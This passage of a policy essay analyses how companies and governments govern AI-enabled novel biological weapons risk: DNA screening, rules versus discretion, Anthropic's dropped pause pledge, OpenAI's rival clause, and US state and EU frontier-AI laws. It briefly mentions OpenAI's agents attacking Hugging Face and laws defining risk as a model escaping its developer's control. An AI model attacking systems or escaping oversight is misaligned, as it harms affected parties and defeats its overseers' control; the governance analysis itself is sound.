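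The scientists quoted there also describe large gaps. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who fears AI-designed weapons, notes that the policy applies only to federally funded researchers and that some of its key terms are vague. He hopes suppliers will end up screening everyone, and he expects much more work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States, that it does not cover machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. Endy doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which must make the system work, will have enough money.

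Congress could extend the screening duty to private customers, as NTI urges in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market, even without an international agreement.

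For novel weapons, the more serious problem is that an AI-designed sequence may not match anything in the databases. To address this, a federal screening standard was due to change on October 13 so that suppliers would look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not published any of the guidance it had promised on how to apply the new standard.

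Judging a DNA sequence by its function is much harder than comparing it with a list. A supplier has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do, usually without testing it, and will probably need biological AI models for this. If developers remove too much data about dangerous viruses from these models' training sets, the models may become worse at recognising dangerous orders.

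## Is it better to fix the rules early or to keep them open?

Companies and legislators can make any of these restrictions a binding duty now, or leave the decision to whoever is in charge when a dangerous model appears. A duty fixed in advance is harder to abandon under pressure, but the people who write it know less than those who would decide later. Economists and lawyers studied this trade-off long before it arose for AI models.

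### Promises that become costly to keep

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are built. They are right, because by then building defences costs less than letting the houses flood. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to show that a government can announce the best available plan and later have good reason to depart from it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The Nobel Prize committee (2004), which honoured the two economists, considered the problem fundamental to many policy decisions.

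The usual remedy is for the government to commit itself in advance, for example by banning houses on the flood plain. Such a rule can still allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule that forbids all flood relief with rules that set in advance how the government will respond to different events.

An AI developer can face the same problem. It may sincerely promise to hold back any model that could help design a new weapon, but by the time it has such a model, it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something similar. A government that promised to restrict the model may also hesitate once hospitals and businesses depend on it.

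In the flood example, the government changes its mind without learning anything new. Changing a plan because the evidence has changed is much easier to defend. A binding rule hinders both kinds of change, and outsiders often cannot tell them apart.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the best-known case for keeping options open. They considered whether to develop a natural area whose value if left alone is still uncertain. Development is irreversible, but an owner who waits can still develop later. Waiting therefore has extra value if better information is coming, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

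The argument for keeping options open supports whichever choice is easier to undo, though people often cite it against early regulation. A legislature can repeal a rule, but nobody can recall a published open-weight model or reverse a pandemic. However, repeal can take years, and if a rule delays a medicine, the deaths of patients who needed it are also irreversible.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that weakens the case for waiting. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choices that let people find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. For AI, this is a reason to sell access to a new model before publishing its weights, because the developer can still withdraw access.

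### How precise should a rule be?

A legislature can act early without settling every detail. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules with standards. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know exactly what it requires before they set out, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time somebody applies them, so rules suit situations that occur often and resemble each other.

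Frontier models are few and differ from one another, which favours flexible standards over detailed rules. A court can apply a standard against reckless driving after the journey, but no fine would make up for a catastrophe caused by an AI model. Somebody would therefore have to apply a standard for dangerous models before release, and developers would have to guess what that person would accept.

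Anthropic's safety policy shows how quickly precise rules can go out of date. The first version, in 2023, required evaluations every three months and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that its methods could not reliably measure the margin. It lengthened the interval to six months because, according to the change log, the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. These changes were sensible, but they also gave the company more room to interpret its own policy.

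### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is meant to combine early action with waiting. The developer promises now to have certain safeguards in place if a model shows a certain ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise such policies in 2023, made the general case for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

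The main advantage of fixing the rules early is that people can agree on the response without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away should expect the promise to be little burden until then. But the promise only works if people can tell when the condition for acting is met and the developer keeps its word.

### An invented example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a future model will be dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 100 unless a rule restricts it. The rule prevents that whole loss but causes a loss of 10 itself.

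A legislature that adopts a binding rule now loses 10 whether or not the danger is real. If it waits, it loses nothing in the 80% of cases where there is no danger. In the other 20%, it loses 10 if a rule arrives in time, which has probability *q*, and 100 if not. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (10*q* + 100 × (1 − *q*)), or 0.2 × (100 − 90*q*).

The legislature could also set up a standing trigger, a rule that takes effect automatically when the danger appears. It costs 1 to maintain and works 90% of the time.

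| | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Bind now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 − 90*q* | 0 | 20 − 18*q* |
| Standing trigger | 20 | 1 | 4.8 |

Waiting is better than binding now only if *q* exceeds about 0.56, and better than the trigger only if *q* exceeds about 0.84. If a rule were certain to arrive in time, the loss from waiting would be only 2, so the chance to learn before acting would reduce the loss by 8. The trigger achieves much of that reduction without relying on a legislature to act quickly.

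### Which numbers would each side dispute?

The trigger does so well partly because of the numbers chosen. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, assuming a legislature that waits has a 50% chance of acting in time.

| Assumption | Bind now | Wait | Standing trigger | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10 | 11 | 4.8 | Trigger |
| The chance of danger is 2% | 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Wait |
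| The loss is 1,000 | 10 | 101 | 22.8 | Bind now |
| The rule costs 30 | 30 | 13 | 8.4 | Trigger |
| The trigger works half the time | 10 | 11 | 12 | Bind now |

Safety advocates, who want binding limits before serious harm occurs, would say that 100 is far too small a loss if the harm could include a pandemic. They would also doubt that a legislature could act in time. Accelerationists, who see early restrictions as the larger danger, would dispute the 20% chance and the cost of the rule. Even a cost of 30 may be too low if the rule delays many medicines.

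Accelerationists can also argue that an early rule would not work, because the people writing it have never seen the danger they are trying to prevent. If the rule has only a 50% chance of working, adopting it now carries an expected loss of 20, the same as never acting. This is a good objection to detailed technical requirements, but a weaker one to a duty to test a model or report the results, because that duty does not depend on guessing the right safeguard.

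Estimates of *q* should depend on what the rule has to do. The chance of acting in time may be high when one company runs the model on its own computers, since the Commerce Department withdrew two commercial models within hours in June 2026. The chance is close to zero for a model with published weights. It is somewhere in between for new legislation, and Congress has still not required every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

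The example also assumes that somebody recognises the danger before the loss occurs. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it has too little evidence to show that the risk is high. Such ambiguity makes both the trigger and waiting work less well. With the invented test from earlier, which missed 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, the trigger's expected loss rises from 4.8 to 7.4, and waiting becomes better than the trigger once *q* exceeds 0.7.

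### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The main real-world case began in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the measures unilaterally.

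The company knew it was making promises about systems that did not yet exist. It defined safeguards for its current models and the next level of danger, and promised to define tests for each later level before training models at the level below. It also considered what to do if rivals were less careful. A footnote to the 2023 policy states that even if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

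Anthropic loosened the arrangement several times before it removed the pledge.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Pledge to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Pledge kept, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
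| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders removed from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace how the exception for rivals widened. The exception meant that the pledge had always been conditional. They add that Anthropic still gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

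Anthropic made two of the changes just before the original wording would have applied to it. It first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had dropped the promise to define the next level's tests about two months earlier, and it narrowed the security standard in May as well. It justified the changes by arguing that thresholds did not fall neatly into levels, and that insiders were not the main danger because an attacker was more likely to get past the classifiers than to steal the model. Those reasons may be sound, but Kydland and Prescott's theory would also predict this timing.

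### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main public reason was the collective action problem, the worry that if a careful company paused, careless ones would take the lead. It also cited its ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements it might not be able to meet alone. RAND considers the highest level on its security scale currently impossible to reach without help from the national security community.

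Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, he says that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws and that he had pushed for it since February 2025. He thought the company would probably reach the higher thresholds before it could meet the security standards attached to them, and that complying might then have meant pausing for years.

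Karnofsky also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so staff felt enormous pressure not to reach that conclusion. Karnofsky does not believe they made unreasonable decisions, but this pressure is a serious problem for any if-then commitment in which the company that would bear the penalty also decides whether the condition is met. In the example, a trigger that fails half the time is worse than no trigger. Dropping the penalty or giving the decision to somebody else could address this conflict of interest.

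There is evidence both that Anthropic was learning and that it was abandoning a promise that had become burdensome. The company seems to have learned that thresholds are harder to recognise than it expected and that some detailed requirements divert effort from better ones. But in 2023 it had already anticipated careless rivals and rejected them as an excuse. Karnofsky also writes that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time. The collective action argument may still be correct, but it rests mostly on things the company could have foreseen.

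### What still binds the company

Appendix A of the current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
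- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These leave out the situation Anthropic itself considers likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If a model crosses only CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, only the promise to copy better safeguards could apply, for example if another company built a more accurate classifier for biology. Karnofsky expects little benefit or harm from the commitments as written, partly because a company knows so little about its competitors' unreleased models.

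Most of what remains is procedure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and about once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Staff can report violations anonymously.

Several procedural duties, including the appointment of an official responsible for the policy, have survived every rewrite of Anthropic's policy since 2023, but the test schedule, the numerical margin and the pledge to pause have not. This is some evidence that rules about who decides and who must be told last longer than rules about which test to use or what to do about the results. But the procedures may have lasted because they have never forced Anthropic to give up a model it wanted to release.

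### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and breaking a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny. A report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

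Their overall view became more favourable. They reasoned that if Anthropic was unlikely to pause, it could either keep the pledge and later invoke the exception for rivals, or drop the pledge openly. They prefer the second option, because relying on the exception would reward Anthropic for arguing that its own models added little risk. But they think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. They add that a company whose main problem is collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

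Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He writes that it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. However, a company under commercial pressure will usually think its reasons are good, and a commitment is most useful when the people bound by it are convinced they should make an exception.

His argument that a public goal can change a company's behaviour without a threat attached is stronger. He believes Anthropic would not have built such strong classifiers without something like the original policy, and that most of the pressure came from staff knowing that leaders had publicly endorsed the aim. Since the rewrite, the company has published a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one of them in October, almost three months early.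 The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological classifiers, at least as effective as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays. This is encouraging, although Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged the result itself.

### A pause without a pledge

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models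 to improve safety*).

The announcement shows that a company can slow down when no rule requires it. It also weakens one of Karnofsky's arguments from February, when he expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and public concern had grown since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Six weeks is also much shorter than the several-year pause Karnofsky feared.

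Anthropic decided when this pause would start and will decide when it ends. It did not tie the pause to any capability threshold, so outsiders cannot predict when the company would pause again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the measures, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to notice this in time and then stop.

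Amodei's plan would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. One would expect this difference if the collective action problem is real, since the company accepts a short delay on its own and asks for a law to impose the longer one on everybody.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

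OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 also allows the company to reduce its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

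The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is sometimes true, but the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. Other companies with similar clauses could then lower their safeguards too.

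OpenAI's conditions make this harder, particularly the duty to announce the change, because critics could then challenge it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met. An outside body could check whether the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as OpenAI claims. That check would be especially useful for novel weapons, where a slightly less capable model might not replace the specialist a team needs.

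### Sunset dates and scheduled reviews

As a middle option between a permanent rule and no rule, a legislature can set a sunset date, on which the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. In the example, suppose that people learn halfway through the period whether the danger is real. If it is not, the rule lapses after costing 5 instead of 10. This possibility lowers the expected cost of binding now from 10 to 6.

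That calculation assumes that legislators renew the rule when they should. If there is a 10% chance that they let it lapse despite a real danger, and the whole loss would come after the expiry date, the expected cost rises to 7.9. Such a lapse is plausible. From 2007, a federal programme required American plants that held dangerous chemicals to protect them from terrorists. Congress let it expire in July 2023, and inspections stopped.

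Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and keep a temporary rule without good reason. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a rule, but how well they decide still depends on whether anyone has collected the evidence. Sunset dates make most sense for burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing certain models, and less sense for lighter requirements, such as a duty to report test results.

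A scheduled review leaves the rule in force while somebody reconsiders it. Under a 2002 law, the US Department of Health and Human Services must review its list of dangerous pathogens and toxins at least every two years. Two years would be too long for AI models, since companies released four frontier models while researchers ran a single laboratory trial. Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests that a very short interval also has drawbacks. A law could set a maximum interval between reviews and also require one after certain events, such as the release of a much more capable model or a serious attempt at misuse.

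### Thresholds set by an agency

A legislature can write a duty into law and let an agency decide which models it covers. Congress might, for example, require independent tests for any model that could substantially help design a novel weapon, and let the agency decide which tests count and what result triggers a restriction. The agency could update those details without a new law and use classified evidence that legislators would not want to publish.

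This arrangement suits the evidence on novel weapons fairly well, because it is much clearer that testing is needed than which test to use. But an agency can be slow too. The US government was still working on its guidance for the new DNA screening standard eleven days before the standard was due to take effect. An agency may also come to depend on the companies it supervises for staff and information, and a new administration can change the agency's priorities.

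Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, American judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is unclear, so if Congress wants an agency to set the threshold, it needs to say so explicitly. It can also limit the agency's freedom, for instance by requiring it to publicly explain any change that makes the threshold harder to reach. Such a requirement would have been useful when Anthropic reworded CB-2 with only a brief explanation.

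### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument but can choose how. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore installations.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic similarly asks developers for a strong argument rather than a fixed list of safeguards. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. One advantage for novel weapons is that a developer could use whatever evidence becomes available, including trials with experts that nobody has run yet.

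But a developer can write a persuasive safety case without finding the real danger. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AI company that wants to release its model has an even stronger reason to reach a reassuring conclusion.

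Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require, but doubts that anyone can specify them in a way that an uncooperative company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one document for its legal obligations in California and another for its own policy. Someone outside a company would therefore need the access and expertise to find the flaws in its argument, and the power to reject it.

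Even voluntary access has been hard to arrange. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI agreed to match it. By December, according to Mowshowitz, the companies had let evaluators in but had not shown them everything employees could see, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that two companies may have very different ideas of a good safety argument, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own argument is adequate.

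## What does the law already require?

Three American states and the European Union have turned parts of these company policies into legal duties. California was the first state to do so, with SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 but postpones its main duties until 2028.

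The three state laws share one template of definitions, thresholds and requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it chooses how capable a model must be before stricter safeguards apply.

### What the states count as a catastrophic risk

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, in the wording of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The others are committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful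 human oversight, and escaping its developer's or user's control.

This level of harm is much lower than the one the companies use for novel weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold requires a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. The state laws also don't distinguish between known and novel weapons, and they don't require that the attackers needed the model. The hypothetical model that halved a capable team's time, and crossed none of the companies' thresholds, could still pose a catastrophic risk under these laws.

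Two exceptions matter for weapons. The first excludes information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. That could exclude much of what a model might tell a beginner about a known weapon, although a developer and a prosecutor might disagree about whether the exception applies when a model assembles scattered facts into a plan. A design for a new weapon would rarely qualify, because nobody has published it.

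The other exception covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. Suppose an AI agent runs a biological design tool for a user, and the tool produces the dangerous sequence. The agent's developer could argue that the agent's contribution was not material because the tool produced the sequence. A prosecutor could reply that the user would never have got the tool to run without the agent. The laws do not define how much help is material.

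### The developer sets the threshold

A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework duties in New York and California are worded slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

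No state official has to approve a threshold, and none of the three laws forbids releasing a model that crosses one. New York came closest to such a ban. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that clause.

Suppose company A sets its threshold at a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, and company B sets its threshold at one that can significantly speed up a team of experts. Each then develops a model that meets company B's threshold but not company A's. Company B must apply the safeguards its framework promises or risk a fine, while company A can release its model as planned. Both have obeyed the law, but company B has greater legal exposure because it promised more.

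A court might decide that a threshold set far too high does not address the catastrophic risk in the statutes. But the statutes give courts no standard for judging that, and they protect statements about risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. An honest mistake about whether a model could help design a weapon would therefore probably not violate them.

Under these laws, if a developer's legal framework promises to halt development when a model reaches a certain level, the state can punish the developer for ignoring that promise. The developer can avoid this by rewriting the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws don't require the justification to be a good one. Such a promise may also be outside the legal framework, for example in Anthropic's separate policy.

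### How would a state find out?

State officials mostly depend on what developers tell them. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. It can publish the report on release day, so officials get no time to examine the model first. It can also redact anything that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets. Some redaction is unavoidable for biological weapons, because the details an outsider needs to check the assessments may also help an attacker.

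Developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. The summaries give officials some information about unreleased models.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. Developers must report them within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. But an incident involving a weapon counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes actual harm, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer does not have to file an incident report when it discovers that its model has crossed a weapons threshold or catches a scientist using the model for suspicious work. Anthropic published its five cases of possible misuse voluntarily.

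Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the law's text largely supports this objection, since it creates no inspectors and requires no audit.

Whistleblowers could still be valuable, because the people who test models for weapons risks are the most likely to notice a poor verdict. California forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist hired from outside to probe a model may therefore have no protection. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute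 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York left whistleblower protections and third-party audits out of its final law.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

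The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state.

This should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own framework. But the law requires the auditor only to check compliance, not to test the model or decide whether the threshold is sensible. In the example above, an auditor could find that companies A and B had both complied. Such an audit would have caught the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024, but it would not necessarily show whether a model can do the work of a leading weapons specialist.

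### Small fines for large companies

In each state, only the attorney general can seek the main fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that these laws count as large. A company that expected to earn billions from a model would lose little by paying the fine, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more.

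### The European rules

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of catastrophic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the European market and can spread widely. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

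The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Most large Western developers signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists CBRN weapons among four risks that every signatory must assess. It explicitly includes weapon design, and it covers both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the harm they could do. The inclusion of increased harm is particularly relevant to novel weapons.

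Signatories to the European code also choose their own thresholds, which the code calls risk tiers, but with more constraints than in the United States. Tiers for weapons must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, add a margin for error, and estimate when it will reach the next tier. A threshold like Anthropic's CB-2 may not count as measurable because it is so hard to test for.

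The code also adds a rule that the state laws lack, one that governs the decision itself as well as the procedure. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the developer makes that determination, and the code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster, although it endorses precaution where scientific data are missing.

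Signatories must usually let qualified independent evaluators test the model too. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account. That exception could matter for novel weapons, since few outsiders have both the biological knowledge and the AI testing experience required.

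Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or recall one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

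The three state laws give no official a comparable power to overrule a developer's judgement. The Commission may lack the expertise to use its power well. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that the Commission's AI safety unit needed to grow to 100 people and recruit much faster.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
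| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Minimum harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | No number |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same | No minimum |
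| Who sets the capability threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, with a justification |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Report of a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest main fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

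### Which models do these laws miss?

The state laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer with a model above the same training threshold still has to publish basic information, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the main fines don't apply to it.

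Legislators use computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Outsiders can also check it more easily than a judgement about weapons expertise. But computing power doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and the state laws would no longer cover it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

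The law leaves a larger gap around biological design tools. The biggest version of Evo 2, the genome model mentioned earlier, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each letter, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That is about 2% of the state limit and a fifth of the European one.

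President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about twenty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any law had adopted the lower threshold.

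Even the lower limit would have missed some dangerous tools. For example, the chemical tool that researchers once used to look for toxic molecules was small and was not trained on biological sequences. A low limit also covers many harmless academic projects. The burden on them would be modest if developers only had to report, but serious if they had to pay for an audit.

Restoring the lower threshold would not by itself bring specialised tools under the state laws, which cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A legislature would have to define biological models separately. The EU's rules are similarly limited to general-purpose models. The Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the 10²⁵ threshold, but a tool that handles only proteins or genomes probably isn't general-purpose.

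The European limit may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the limit or adding measures of capability.

### How easily can the rules change?

The state laws require developers to write and publish a framework and to meet reporting duties, but leave the framework's content to developers. The states have also planned for parts of these laws to go out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature would still have to pass any amendment, and the review does not have to consider the definition of catastrophic risk.

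New York gave its officials more freedom. A new office within the Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. It could plausibly ask developers to report when a model crosses a weapons threshold, but it has no clear authority to set the threshold or block a release. Illinois officials must publish an annual report from 2029 and can use it to suggest changes to their state's law.

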